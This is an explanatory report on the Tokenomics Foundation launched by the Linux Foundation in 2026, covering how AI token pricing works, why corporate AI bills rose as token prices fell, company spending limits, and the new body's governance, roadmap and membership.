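# The Tokenomics Foundation and the measurement of returns on AI spending

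## What a token is and how companies pay for AI

On 4 August 2026 the Linux Foundation launched the Tokenomics Foundation, an industry body that will write open standards for measuring what companies spend on AI and what they get back. Thirty organisations joined as initial members. The Linux Foundation (2026) attributes the launch to a widening gap between what organisations spend on AI and their ability to measure and manage it.

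The Linux Foundation is a nonprofit that hosts open-source software, whose code anyone may read, use and change. Its projects include the Linux operating system, Kubernetes (which runs software across many servers) and PyTorch (a toolkit for building AI models). It also hosts the FinOps Foundation. FinOps is the practice of tracking, allocating and managing variable technology spending. Companies developed it for cloud computing, where the bill depends on what engineers use each month. As Fuller explains in *FinOps and Tokenomics* (2026), FinOps staff compare the bill with the forecast, trace the difference to a team and a workload, and get that team to take responsibility for it. They do not usually choose the AI model or design the system around it.

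"Tokenomics" has two unrelated meanings. In cryptocurrency, it refers to the supply rules of a digital asset, and a token is something a person owns. In AI, according to Storment's *Token Economics* (2026), a token is a unit of computation, and tokenomics concerns what AI output costs to produce and use, and what it is worth. Its scope is less settled. In May 2026, Storment described it as FinOps applied to AI. In August, Fuller argued that neither FinOps nor tokenomics contains the other, since tokenomics also covers energy, hardware, system design and the price at which a company sells its own AI product. The Linux Foundation's definition is closer to Fuller's because it covers the production, consumption and value of AI.

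### Tokens and their prices

Software cuts text into tokens, each a short word or a piece of a longer one, before a language model processes it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says in *Pricing* that a token is roughly four characters, or three quarters of an English word. The exact count varies with the language and the model, so two suppliers can charge the same price per million tokens and still bill different amounts for the same document. Software also converts sound and pictures into tokens. Google counts a second of speech in its live translation model as 25 tokens, and a second of generated 720p video as 5,792.

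Suppliers price several kinds of token separately. Input tokens are everything the buyer's software sends to the model: standing instructions, reference documents, the conversation so far and the user's new message. Output tokens are what the model returns. Many models also produce reasoning tokens while working towards an answer. Google's price list includes these in the output rate, so a buyer can pay for a lot of text that the end user never reads. Cached tokens are repeated input that the supplier has stored and bills at a discount. OpenAI calculates the charge by multiplying the number of tokens of each kind by the rate for that kind and adding up the results.

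Output usually costs three to five times as much as input, according to the FinOps Foundation's *Managing AI Token Costs from Direct Model Provider APIs*. Suppliers do not publish the costs behind their rates, but the way models run probably accounts for part of the gap. A model processes a whole prompt in parallel, which keeps the chips busy calculating. It then generates the answer one token at a time, and the hardware has to read the model's parameters from memory again for each new token, so the same expensive machine does less work. Storment describes the first phase as limited by computing power and the second by memory bandwidth.

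The gap between large and small models is much wider. The standard rates below, in dollars per million tokens, come from Anthropic's product pages (*Claude Fable 5.2*, *Claude Sonnet 5.5* and *Claude Haiku 5.5*) and OpenAI's *Flagship models* page. The GPT-6 Luna figures come from a slightly earlier version of the OpenAI page.

| Model | Input | Cached input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 8.00 | 0.20 | 40.00 |
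| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 2.00 | 0.20 | 10.00 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 (prompts up to 100,000 tokens) | 0.10 | from 0.01 | 0.50 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 8.00 | 0.40 | 40.00 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.00 | 0.10 | 10.00 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.50 |

At both companies, the largest model costs 80 times as much per token as the smallest. The two companies charge the same as each other for input and for output at each of the three levels, and differ mainly in their prices for cached input.

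Suppliers charge for putting text into the cache, in addition to the cached rate for rereading it. At Anthropic, storing a passage for five minutes costs 1.25 times the normal input rate, and rereading it costs 0.1 times that rate on most models. Using a passage twice therefore costs 1.35 times the normal price of a single use, instead of 2 times. Storing it for an hour costs twice the input rate, so caching saves money only after two rereads (2.2 times the single-use price, instead of 3). Google, by contrast, charges an hourly storage fee on top of the reread price.

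In batch processing, the buyer submits many requests at once, accepts that the answers will come later, and pays half price at both Anthropic and Google. OpenAI also offers intermediate discounts on some models, with 30% off if it can take up to two hours to finish the work and 40% off if it can take up to eight. Faster responses cost extra. A million output tokens from Claude Opus 5.5 cost $10 in a batch, $20 at the standard rate and $40 in a faster mode.

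List prices can also change while a buyer keeps using the same model in the same way. Google's rates for Gemini 3.7 Flash, a mid-priced model, are due to double on 1 January 2027, from $0.75 and $3.75 per million tokens to $1.50 and $7.50.

### A support assistant's token bill

Take a company that uses an AI assistant to answer customer support tickets. The numbers are invented. The assistant handles 100,000 tickets a month, and each ticket uses 20,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens. The company pays $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, the rates that Anthropic lists for Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older mid-range model. The cost of one ticket is then:

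- Input: 20,000 × $3 / 1,000,000 = $0.06
- Output: 1,000 × $15 / 1,000,000 = $0.015
- Total: $0.075

Over 100,000 tickets that comes to $7,500 a month. A ticket handled by staff costs the company $4.

Twenty thousand tokens is about 15,000 English words, far more than any customer writes. Most of it would be instructions, help articles, account records and earlier messages, which the software resends with every call because the model keeps nothing between calls. Input therefore makes up 80% of this bill, even though an input token costs a fifth as much as an output token. The FinOps Foundation reports the same pattern for conversational applications in general, but the ratio of input to output tokens here, 20 to 1, is higher than the typical chatbot's, which it puts between 4 to 1 and 8 to 1. The ratio is closer to its figure for document analysis, which fits an assistant that reads a lot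 of reference material to write a short reply.

The same tokens would cost $5,000 a month on Claude Sonnet 5.5, $20,000 on Claude Fable 5.2 and $250 on Claude Haiku 5.5. These figures don't account for caching, which would probably lower them. More than two tickets arrive a minute on average, so the standing instructions would rarely expire from even a five-minute cache during working hours.

### Six ways to buy, and what each invoice shows

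Whether the company ever sees the $7,500 as a separate figure depends on where it buys. The FinOps Foundation distinguishes six channels.

The first way is to buy directly from the model maker. The company's software calls the model through an API, an interface that lets one program use another, and the company pays by the token. A developer can open an account with a credit card in minutes, sometimes before the purchasing department knows about it. The invoice breaks usage down at most by project, workspace or API key (the code that identifies the caller), not by department or product. The company can see what its support assistant costs if the assistant has its own key, but when engineers share one key among several tools, it gets a single total that it cannot divide afterwards. In the September 2026 State of Tokenomics survey, which the FinOps Foundation cites, 23% of respondents asked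 suppliers for more transparency and more detailed data, while 4% asked for lower prices.

Cloud providers resell many of the same models, often at similar prices, through services such as Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI. The charges appear on a cloud bill that the company already knows how to divide among its teams, often in FOCUS, an open format for billing data. How much detail the bill shows depends on the arrangement. Anthropic also sells its own platform through Amazon's marketplace, where it converts all token use into "Claude Consumption Units" at one cent each. The support assistant would add 750,000 units to a single line on the Amazon bill, and the company would have to check Anthropic's console to see which models and token types those units covered.

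Model routers give a company access to many suppliers' models through one connection. Some are aggregators, which resell access through prepaid credits or a single invoice, and that invoice may not show which models were used. Other routers are software that the company runs itself. The original suppliers still bill the company, which can easily use the router to record who made each request. In the same survey, 86% of respondents were using or evaluating a router.

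A company can also run an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, on its own or rented hardware. It then pays for hours on graphics processors (GPUs), storage, networking, and the staff who run the system, rather than by the token. The bill for a given set of machines is the same whether they answer 100,000 tickets or sit idle, so the company has to count its own tokens to work out what each one cost.

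Companies that buy AI as part of other software often can't see how many tokens they use. The support company, for example, might buy a help-desk product with an assistant built in. The vendor picks the model, pays for the tokens and charges per user or for an add-on, so the invoice looks like any other software subscription. Storment notes that some vendors have begun to show customers their token use but that many have not.

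AI tools for software developers, the last of the six, are billed in two ways. The vendor may charge a fee per user plus usage, in which case the buyer sees as much detail as the vendor chooses to provide. Alternatively, the buyer supplies its own API key, and the charges appear on the model maker's invoice with everything else. Some products offer both options. Storment warns that the subscription fee on such tools is now just the minimum, with most of the spending going to variable charges, and that finance departments that had budgeted for a fixed subscription discovered this in 2025 and early 2026.

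### Why the bill does not show a return

Return on investment is the gain from a spending decision minus its cost, divided by its cost. At $4 a ticket, staff would have cost the company $400,000 to handle 100,000 tickets. The company spent $7,500 on AI instead, so its return appears to be more than 52 times what it spent.

That holds only if the assistant resolved every ticket. If it resolved none and staff had to deal with all 100,000 afterwards, the token bill would still be $7,500, because the model read and wrote just as much. The staff would still cost $400,000, and the return would be minus 100%. On token costs alone, the company breaks even once the assistant resolves about 1,900 tickets a month, just under 2% of the total. For this workload, the price of tokens matters much less than the number of tickets the assistant actually resolves, which doesn't appear on any of the six kinds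 of invoice.

Counting tokens more carefully would not show what they are worth. Fuller compares tokens to kilowatt hours, the unit in which a meter records electricity. The comparison works for metering but not for value, because one kilowatt hour does the same job as the next. *Computational Challenges in Token Economics* (2026) reviews research that treats tokens as goods that differ in production cost and in their effect on the result. An assistant's 1,000 output tokens cost the same whether they give correct refund instructions or wrong ones. The paper also notes that economic models of tokens may treat their value as already known, but the support company has yet to find it out.

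The FinOps Foundation makes a similar point with its own invented support desk, where the cost per ticket falls from $0.31 to $0.18. It treats that drop as the cost side of a decision. Before calling it evidence of value, the foundation also asks for a baseline (what the work cost before), the number of tickets actually resolved, and the full cost, including the databases, monitoring and staff time that are not on the token bill. The company saves the $4 only if it ends up paying for less staff time or puts that time to another use worth as much.

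## Why AI bills rose while token prices fell

The support company's $7,500 bill is the product of three quantities, and so is any other AI bill that a supplier charges by the token:

spending = tasks × tokens per task × average price per token

A lower price reduces the bill only if the other two factors together grow by less than the price falls. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that tokens drop to a fifth of their old price. The company turns its assistant into an agent that uses ten times as many tokens per ticket and handles three times as many tickets. The bill is multiplied by 1/5 × 10 × 3 = 6, rising to $45,000 a month, and each ticket costs 15 cents instead of 7.5.

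The formula is true by definition, so it can show where a bill's growth came from but not why it happened. Some companies use a longer version. *Running a Software Factory Efficiently at Uber Scale* (Medisetty, 2026) describes how Uber's engineers multiply six terms: users, sessions per user, turns per session, requests per turn, tokens per request and price per token. The first two correspond roughly to the number of tasks, and Uber wants them to grow. Most of its cost-cutting targets the next three, which make up the tokens per task.

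### Token prices

Until 2025, the price of a given level of AI ability fell steeply. OpenAI cut its per-token prices by nearly 90% between March 2023 and November 2024, according to the DeepLearning.AI article *Prices Tumble*. The article attributes the drop to competition, open models and more efficient computing. Cuts continued unevenly after that. YipitData, a market research firm, lists a 67% reduction when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025.

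Buyers who always want the best model have saved much less. GPT-4 Turbo, OpenAI's leading model in late 2023, cost $10 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens. The largest current models from Anthropic and OpenAI cost $8 for input and $40 for output. Over three years, the input price fell by a fifth and the output price rose by a third, though the new models can do far more.

In May 2026, Storment wrote that list prices were still falling, but more slowly and mostly among the cheaper models. Price changes since then have been mixed. Claude Sonnet 5.5 costs a third less than Sonnet 4.5, but output from Claude Fable 5.2 costs twice as much as output from Opus 5.5, and Google is about to raise the price of Gemini 3.7 Flash.

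The average price in the formula depends on list prices, the models a company picks and how much of its input it caches. Two indices track what buyers pay. Ramp, which manages company spending, found that American businesses paid $1.15 per million tokens at the peak in March 2026 and 68 cents by early September, a 41% drop (Fortune, 2026). An index from the data company Silicon Data peaked in May and then fell 20% to $1.62, according to Okoone's *AI token spending has fallen 20% from its may peak*. That was still above its level in December, when the index began. Silicon Data's price is more than twice Ramp's, probably because the two indices cover different buyers.

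A change in the mix of models can move these averages even when no supplier changes a price. Among Ramp's customers, the share of usage going to frontier models (the most capable ones) fell from about 53% in early August to 45% by September, which would account for some of the drop. The Silicon Data index is a rate per million tokens, so a doubling means that the average token cost twice as much, whatever happened to total spending. Rogelberg (2026), in *After blowing through its entire 2026 AI budget in months*, mistakenly cites the index as evidence that spending on language models had doubled since late 2025.

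### Tokens per task

The number of tokens per task rose because many models now produce reasoning tokens before they answer and because the use of agents has spread. Agents carry out a job over many steps, such as searching files, running a program and reading the result. Each step is a new call to the model that resends much of what came before, so the token count can grow faster than the number of steps.

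How engineers build an agent also greatly affects how many tokens it uses. Medisetty's team ran the same database queries with two methods. In the first, the model kept checking whether the query had finished and read everything that came back. In the second, it wrote a short script that waited for the query to finish and returned a summary. A query with a one-row answer used 903 tokens with the first method and 402 with the second. For 50 rows of a very wide table, the counts were 1,431,594 and 900.

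Storment gives the common estimate that reasoning and agentic work uses 5 to 30 times as many tokens as an equivalent chat, but cites no source for it. The estimate may come from the research firm Gartner. *Microsoft reports are exposing AI's real cost problem* (Angelo, 2026) summarises a Gartner forecast that makes the same comparison, though the article says only that agents need "far more" tokens per task. Storment's essay also estimates that a query that uses document retrieval, a reasoning model and three tool calls may take 10 to 100 times as many tokens as a direct prompt to a smaller model. Both ranges are rules of thumb. A company that budgeted from them could be wrong by a factor of six or ten, so it would do better to measure how many tokens its own tasks use.

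The Next Web's *Token prices fell 98%. Enterprise AI bills tripled* puts the cost of a simple AI interaction in 2023 at about $0.04 and that of an interaction with a system of coordinated agents in 2026 at about $1.20, 30 times as much. If token prices fell over that period, the number of tokens per interaction must have grown by more than 30 times. The comparison is imperfect because the two systems do different jobs, so some of the extra cost pays for extra work.

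### The number of tasks

Most consumption figures combine the first two factors in the formula, because suppliers count tokens and very few organisations publish a count of tasks. Storment reports that the telecoms company AT&T went from about 8 billion to 27 billion tokens a day after it introduced multi-agent systems. Google processed about 1.3 quadrillion tokens a month, roughly 130 times as many as a little over a year earlier, but that total presumably includes its consumer products, so it is a poor guide to corporate use.

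OpenAI's *The state of enterprise AI* (2025) counts more than 9,000 organisations that had each processed over 10 billion tokens, including nearly 200 that had processed more than a trillion. Average use of reasoning tokens per organisation had risen about 320-fold. Reasoning models were new, so growth from a very small base probably explains much of that increase.

Uber's data come closer to separating the factors. Between February and August 2026, the number of employees using its AI agents each week grew sevenfold, and weekly requests to the models grew 9.4-fold. Requests per user therefore rose by only about a third, so most of the growth in requests came from more people using the tools.

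To explain why spending rose as tokens got cheaper, Rogelberg invokes the Jevons paradox, named after William Stanley Jevons, who observed in 1865 that coal consumption had soared even though better steam engines used coal more efficiently. A lower price raises total spending only if a 1% fall in price leads to more than a 1% rise in use. That may well be true of tokens, but the figures above don't establish it. Agents also became much more capable during these years, and employers told staff to use them, so consumption might have soared even if prices had stayed constant.

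### The claim that prices fell 98% and bills tripled

The Next Web's headline for its article about the plans for the Tokenomics Foundation is a common summary of the problem. The headline's two numbers measure different things over different periods.

The 98% figure is the fall in the price of "GPT-4-equivalent performance", from $20 per million tokens in late 2022 to about $0.40. It holds quality fixed, so it applies to a company that was content with a 2023 model and kept looking for the cheapest equivalent. The starting point is wrong, because GPT-4 went on sale in March 2023, at $30 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens, according to Deerfield Green's *Enterprise AI cost intelligence*. Those prices would make the fall slightly larger. An adviser quoted in TechNewsWorld's *AI Costs Continue to Rise Despite Falling Token Prices* gives the same 98% but dates it from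 early 2024, which suggests that people are repeating the number without its definition.

The source of "tripled" is harder to trace. The article says bills rose 320%, citing several unnamed industry analyses, but a 320% rise would make a bill 4.2 times as large. A likely source is *State of Generative AI in the Enterprise*, from the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures, which estimates that companies spent $11.5 billion on generative AI in 2024 and $37 billion in 2025. The 2025 figure is 3.2 times the 2024 figure, or 320% of it.

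If that is the source, the number is a market total rather than a typical company's bill, so it grows when new customers start buying as well as when old ones buy more. Menlo Ventures's (2025) definition includes model training and AI applications but leaves out chips, AI features inside existing software, and revenue from running models at cloud providers such as Amazon and Microsoft, where many companies buy their tokens. Other definitions give very different totals, and *Reconciling Enterprise AI Revenue* finds that four widely cited figures for 2025 differ by up to 40 times. The Next Web also reports that the average company's AI budget grew nearly sixfold, from $1.2 million in 2024 to $7 million in 2026.

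The consulting firm Bain provides better figures in a June 2026 brief that Rogelberg cites. Between December 2024 and December 2025, the price of tokens halved and the number consumed grew by 450%, to 5.5 times its earlier level. Multiplying the two changes puts spending at 2.75 times its earlier level, so bills may indeed have nearly tripled in a year, but while prices fell by 50% rather than 98%.

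### From subscriptions to metered contracts

A company's AI bill can rise when its contract changes, even if its usage and the supplier's list prices stay the same. Under a flat subscription, an extra token costs the buyer nothing, so staff have no reason to economise and the supplier bears the cost of heavy use. Switching to a metered contract shifts that cost to the buyer.

Anthropic made this change for its enterprise customers in April 2026. According to Storment, their contracts had previously included an allowance of tokens, but they now pay a per-user fee that includes no tokens and commit in advance to buying a certain amount of token use. Anthropic also stopped customers on its flat-rate Pro and Max plans from using those plans with other companies' agent software. Industry analysts had estimated that such software used about five times as much computing as the plans' prices allowed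 for.

Other suppliers had the same problem. GitHub, Microsoft's platform for software developers, stopped accepting new sign-ups for its Copilot coding assistant because agents used more than its prices could cover, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Uber's tech chief says the AI 'tokenmaxxing' era is ending*. The Chinese business columnist 江瀚视野 (2026) reports in *四个月烧光全年AI预算，为啥连Uber也烧不起token了？* that by June GitHub was moving Copilot to billing by the token. Angelo (2026), in *Uber burned through its entire 2026 AI budget in four months*, quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying in March that people would buy AI "on a meter", like electricity and water.

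An employee of the travel company Priceline said that a routine renewal with Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, was four to five times as expensive as before, according to The Next Web. Chandonnet (2026) reports in *AI token costs are forcing companies to rethink how they hire* that the software company Pylon was approaching 150 employees on its Anthropic plan, the point at which its bill would more than triple. Facing a $1.4 million bill, Pylon decided to limit token use by some non-technical staff.

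### Budget overruns at Uber and Microsoft

The best-known overrun was Uber's. In April 2026 its chief technology officer, Praveen Neppalli Naga, told The Information, a technology news site, that "the budget I thought I would need is blown away already" (quoted in Tech Newsday's *Uber's AI coding push is blowing past budgets as usage surges*, 2026). Fortune and Axios also carried the story, but outlets disagree about which budget it was. Angelo describes it as the 2026 budget for AI coding tools, spent in four months, and Stanciuc as the budget for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Mills (2026), in *Uber cuts AI costs even as usage jumps*, refers to the IT budget and the first quarter. The narrower versions are more plausible, since Naga was talking about coding tools. Uber has not disclosed the amount, so it is unclear whether it spent recklessly or made a very low forecast. Its AI-related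 costs had risen sixfold between 2024 and March 2026, according to Port's *Inside the Software Factory*.

Uber then kept its AI spending from rising further without reducing use. Medisetty reports that the total has been roughly stable since April. Constellation Research's *Uber controls token spend, outlines AI use cases* records that Uber's finance chief also told investors in August that spending was broadly stable. The 9.4-fold growth in requests is counted from February, so it can't be combined with the spending figure to give a cost per request. For a single model, though, the cost of 1,000 requests fell by almost 34% from its peak. Uber stored repeated input for an hour instead of five minutes, limited how much text a session could accumulate, and gave simpler work to cheaper models.

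Microsoft is a less clear case. In December 2025 it gave thousands of employees access to Claude Code, and in May 2026 The Verge reported that the company was cancelling most of those licences. According to The Decoder, the change affected the division responsible for Windows, Office and Surface. Microsoft said officially that it was consolidating on its own tool, GitHub Copilot CLI, while The Verge's sources said that saving money before the end of the financial year was a major motive. These explanations could both be true. Because Microsoft sells a competing product, it had a reason to switch its developers regardless of price, and neither account says that it had exceeded a budget.

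Storment told the news site TechCrunch about worse overruns, saying that some companies, which Storment didn't name, were at three times their entire 2026 token budget by April. StrictlyVC reprints the remarks. Taken literally, the figure means these companies were spending at nine times the planned rate.

### Tokenmaxxing and the spending limits that followed

Many of these companies had encouraged the AI use that put them over budget. Stanciuc defines "tokenmaxxing" as spending ever more on AI on the assumption that more use means more value. Uber ranked its teams by how much they used AI tools. At Meta, an employee built a leaderboard called "Claudeonomics". SemiAnalysis, a research firm, reports that Meta's staff used over 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, and that one person used about 280 billion of them. At the $1.15 per million that Ramp's customers were paying in March, that person's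 tokens would have cost around $320,000, though Meta's own price may have been quite different.

Token counts appealed to managers because they were easy to collect and showed that staff had adopted the tools. Some executives also expected heavy use. Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, which sells the chips that produce tokens, said it would be deeply alarming if an engineer who cost $500,000 used less than $250,000 worth of tokens, according to the research firm Everest Group.

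The measure failed partly because employees could inflate it. Some Meta employees had agents do research for hours just to climb the rankings, and the dashboard closed soon after The Information reported on it. Uber's president, Andrew Macdonald, said in May that it was very hard to connect usage statistics with an increase in useful features for customers. Jellyfish, which sells software for managing engineering teams, found that the heaviest token users were about twice as productive as lighter users but used ten times as many tokens, or five times as many per unit of output. The extra tokens could still be worth buying if they cost little compared with an engineer's salary. However, the comparison doesn't show that the tokens caused the higher productivity, since better engineers may use more AI.

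Constantin (2026) reports in *Tokenminimizing* that by June 2026, AT&T, Meta, Uber and Walmart were limiting employees' AI use and Amazon had scrapped its leaderboard. Uber set its limit at $1,500 a month for each employee. 江瀚视野, citing Bloomberg, says the limit applied to each tool separately and staff could ask for more. In July, Tesla was preparing a limit of $200 a week, according to PYMNTS's *Tesla Pumps Brakes on In-House AI Usage* (2026). In November, Apple lowered the limit for some engineers from $300 to $200 a day, and some teams were held to $25, according to Slashdot's *Apple Is Putting Employees On an AI Budget* (2026), which cites Bloomberg.

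The lowest figure came from the consulting firm Accenture. Cox (2026), in *Accenture Tells Employees They Can Now Spend Only $29 on Claude*, reported a monthly limit of $29 in October, when some employees had been spending as much as $1,000. Accenture denied that this was a firm limit. Waterschoot (2026), in *AI is getting the travel-policy treatment*, wrote that the company funds $29 centrally, and that anything above it needs authorisation and comes out of a project's budget.

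An Apple engineer who used the full $200 every working day would spend about $4,200 a month, roughly 145 times Accenture's central funding. Different jobs need different amounts of AI, but a range that wide suggests companies set budgets by what they could afford, without knowing what the use was worth. A flat limit also stops work regardless of whether it is valuable or wasteful.

### Forecasts to 2030

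Goldman Sachs forecasts that global token use will grow 24-fold between 2026 and 2030, to 120 quadrillion tokens a month. The Linux Foundation cited this forecast when it announced its plans for the Tokenomics Foundation. The forecast implies about 5 quadrillion tokens a month in 2026 and growth of roughly 120% a year, and it depends on consumers and companies adopting agents widely. It covers token use, not spending. If use grew that much, the average price per token would have to fall by 96% for total spending to stay level.

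Gartner expects that running a very large model will cost AI companies nearly 90% less in 2030 than in 2025. If both forecasts were right, spending would still rise about 2.4-fold even if suppliers passed on the whole saving, which Gartner doesn't expect them to do. But the top 1% of spenders in Ramp's data cut their AI spending per employee by nearly 10% in August 2026. Because prices were also falling, they may have done this without using fewer tokens.

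## How the Tokenomics Foundation was set up and who runs it

The Linux Foundation announced its plan for the Tokenomics Foundation on 3 June 2026, when several large companies had just begun to limit their employees' AI use. Twelve organisations expressed initial support, which is a looser commitment than membership. According to It's FOSS's *Linux Foundation Wants Open Standards for What AI is Actually Costing You*, the formal launch was planned for the following week at FinOps X, the FinOps Foundation's conference in San Diego.

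At FinOps X on 10 June 2026, the Linux Foundation announced Tokenomicon, a conference on the economics of AI. TechTarget's *Linux Foundation announces 'Tokenomicon' at FinOps X 2026* describes it as a broader framing of FinOps X, and the two events share dates and venues. Regional meetings are scheduled for Amsterdam in September 2026 and London in February 2027, with the main event in San Diego in June 2027 (Linux Foundation, 2026). The Linux Foundation also launched a certificate called AI Value to prepare people for standards that the Tokenomics Foundation had not yet written.

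The Tokenomics Foundation's Governing Board first met on 30 July, five days before the launch. The State of Tokenomics survey followed in September. The Tokenomics Foundation had also published several explanatory papers by the time the FinOps Foundation cited the survey in its paper on token costs.

The Tokenomics Foundation's leaders came from the FinOps Foundation. J.R. Storment, who was executive director of the FinOps Foundation in June, holds the same title at the Tokenomics Foundation. Mike Fuller, the FinOps Foundation's chief technology officer, is also on the Tokenomics Foundation's technical staff.

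### Who decides what

The Governing Board helps set the direction and spends the money. In June the Linux Foundation planned for a technical committee to develop the specifications, benchmarks and frameworks. By August it had divided that job between the Technical Steering Committee, which agrees on which problems to tackle, and working groups of members, which write the material.

The committee did not yet exist at the launch, and the Linux Foundation's announcements don't list the committee's members or include a charter or the rule for approving a finished document. Two board members have identified themselves: Amit Kinha of DoiT, which sells cloud services and software for controlling their cost, and SHI, a technology reseller.

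The FinOps Foundation's rules show how such a body can work, though the Tokenomics Foundation is governed separately and may have different rules. Each premier member appoints one representative to the FinOps Foundation's board, while general members elect one for every ten companies, according to the foundation's *Governing Board*. The board also includes practitioners with no connection to vendors, the executive director and the chair of the technical council. People on one body otherwise have no vote on the other, but the board has some influence over technical work because it chooses three of the council's 15 members, according to the FinOps Foundation's *Technical Advisory Council*.

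Contributors to FOCUS, the open format for billing data, prepare a working draft, and the FOCUS Steering Committee decides whether to ratify it as a standard. The committee ratified version 1.4 on 4 June 2026, and the Linux Foundation announced its general release six days later. Version 1.5 is still a working draft, with ratification due in December. The Tokenomics Foundation helps pay for this work, but the FOCUS committee approves it.

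### Intellectual property, fees and adoption

The Tokenomics Foundation (2026) says it is legally a series of LF Projects, LLC. A series company keeps each project's assets and debts separate within one legal entity, so the Linux Foundation can add a project without creating a new company for it.

The Tokenomics Foundation publishes its website under the Creative Commons Attribution 4.0 licence, which lets anyone copy, adapt and sell the material if they credit the source. The licence covers copyright but not patents. If a working group wrote a member's patented method of metering tokens into a standard, companies that followed the standard might owe that member royalties. Standards bodies usually guard against this by having participants agree in advance to license any patent that a standard requires. The Linux Foundation calls the working groups "IP-managed", which probably refers to such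 an agreement, but its announcements don't include the terms.

They don't include membership fees either. Other Linux Foundation bodies charge annual fees and offer different levels of membership. Under the Linux Foundation's agreement for the x402 Foundation, which looks after an online payments protocol, each membership renews automatically unless the member gives notice before 1 December.

The Tokenomics Foundation's standards have no legal force unless a regulator or a contract refers to them, so the pressure on suppliers to adopt them has to come mainly from customers. In TFiR's *Open Frameworks for AI Token Visibility, Governance, and ROI*, Fuller describes an effort to get practitioners to push model makers and cloud providers for better billing data. Storment advises finance chiefs to look at how their contracts expose token-level data. The support company from the earlier sections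 could ask for such data when it next negotiates with its supplier, but with a bill of $7,500 a month (an invented figure), it would have much less bargaining power than a bank the size of JPMorgan Chase.

### The August roadmap

The Linux Foundation listed eight pieces of work at the launch. The table compares that list with the Tokenomics Foundation publications that the FinOps Foundation cites in its paper on token costs.

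| Roadmap item | Purpose | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions | Define tokenomics, token value and token density | Partly published, in *What Is AI Tokenomics?* |
| Full-cost reference model | Show every component of the cost of AI | Published, as *Total Cost of AI* |
| Cost to serve | Measure the full cost of a call | Planned |
| Value measurement | Relate spending to outcomes | Planned |
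| Education and certification | Offer a foundation course and credential | Planned; the related AI Value certificate dates from June |
| Big-T Framework | Classify workloads before choosing a model | Published, as *Big-T Notation* |
| Token cost telemetry | Add details of AI use to billing data | Working draft of FOCUS 1.5 |
| AI Value Frameworks | Show the return on the full cost of AI | Planned |

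The Tokenomics Foundation has also published a seven-layer description of the AI supply chain, an explainer on prompt caching and a guide to what FOCUS 1.5 will cover.

The foundation has made the most progress so far on vocabulary and classification. These are easier to agree on than a measure of value, and the later work depends on them, since two companies can't compare their cost per call until they agree on which costs to include. But the support company wants to know whether its assistant pays for itself, and the foundation has only planned the work that would help most with that.

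### Who joined

In the launch announcement, the Linux Foundation said there were 30 initial members but named only 29. The thirtieth may be Salesforce, whose chief availability officer, Nishant Gupta, supplied a statement. But the Linux Foundation had published an identical statement in June, so this one could be left over from then. Estrada (2026), in *JPMorgan Chase, Accenture and others are teaming up on a new venture*, counted 29 members and named Booking.com and KPMG among the founding supporters, although neither is on the Linux Foundation's August list.

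The 29 named members can be grouped by their main business:

| Main business | Members | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers of AI | BNY, GoDaddy, JPMorganChase | 3 |
| Suppliers of cloud services, hardware and business software | Broadcom, Hitachi, IBM, Lenovo, Nebius, Oracle, SAP, ServiceNow | 8 |
| Consultancies and resellers | Accenture, DoiT, SHI, WWT | 4 |
| Sellers of tools for managing technology costs and use | Calero, Cast AI, Finout, Flexera, Greenpixie, Kion, North Cloud, Pay-i, PointFive, Revenium, Stacklet, Vantage, Xosphere, Yarken | 14 |

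Some companies belong in more than one row. All of them presumably buy AI, and Hitachi and Lenovo are large enough to count as major buyers. IBM, Broadcom, ServiceNow and DoiT also sell software for managing technology costs, which brings the number of members that do so to at least 18 out of 29.

Seven of the twelve June supporters became members. The other five, Booking.com, Google Cloud, KPMG, Microsoft and Salesforce, are missing from the August list. They had only expressed support, and large companies can take months to approve a membership, so their absence doesn't show that they withdrew. Google Cloud and Microsoft were also among the four supporters that did not supply statements for the June announcement.

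OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon were on neither list. It is unclear whether they or the five missing supporters have joined since August.

The Linux Foundation had said in June that the new body would bring together AI buyers, the largest cloud companies and the makers of the most capable models. The August list includes Oracle and IBM, which run clouds, and Nebius, which rents out computing power for AI. IBM also makes its own models. But the companies that send most of the invoices are missing. A company can work out its own staff and database costs without these suppliers, but it can't break down its token charges if they never recorded the details or won't release them.

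But suppliers can adopt a standard without joining. The FinOps Foundation says several public cloud providers already report token use in FOCUS, using general-purpose columns for units and quantities because the current version has none specifically for AI.

### Whether sellers could shape the rules

Many members sell products or services that the standards will affect, so there is a risk that the standards will suit them. Some have been open about their commercial motives. Shane Cronin, who heads SHI's spend optimisation services, told Channel Dive that SHI had joined early to help build the frameworks and influence the industry, because there "certainly won't be space for everyone to have a solution". Broadcom's Sreenivasan Rajagopal used the launch announcement to promote Broadcom's product for defining and measuring AI investments.

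Other members want the standards to cover the problem they sell a solution to. Laurent Gil, president of Cast AI, said the company's research had found that companies use only 5% of their graphics processor capacity, and that most of a token's cost is therefore idle hardware. Cast AI sells software that makes better use of such hardware. Greenpixie, which sells data on the carbon emissions of computing, wants energy and carbon considered alongside cost. Both may be right about what companies overlook, but they would also gain customers if a standard required companies to measure it.

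Small differences in a definition can greatly change the apparent return. In the invented support case, a ticket handled by staff costs $4. If a standard counted another 1,000 tickets a month as resolved by the assistant, the apparent saving would rise by $4,000, more than half the token bill. A vendor would benefit if a ticket counted as resolved once the customer stopped replying, but the support company would be better off if it counted only after a week or two without another message from the customer.

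Estrada asked Storment how the foundation would keep its framework from favouring suppliers over buyers. Storment replied that the Linux Foundation has long brought organisations together on neutral ground, and that the new foundation focuses first on the needs of companies that use AI. Members work together on "pre-competitive" technology, frameworks and benchmarks so that they don't each duplicate the work. They then compete on their own products.

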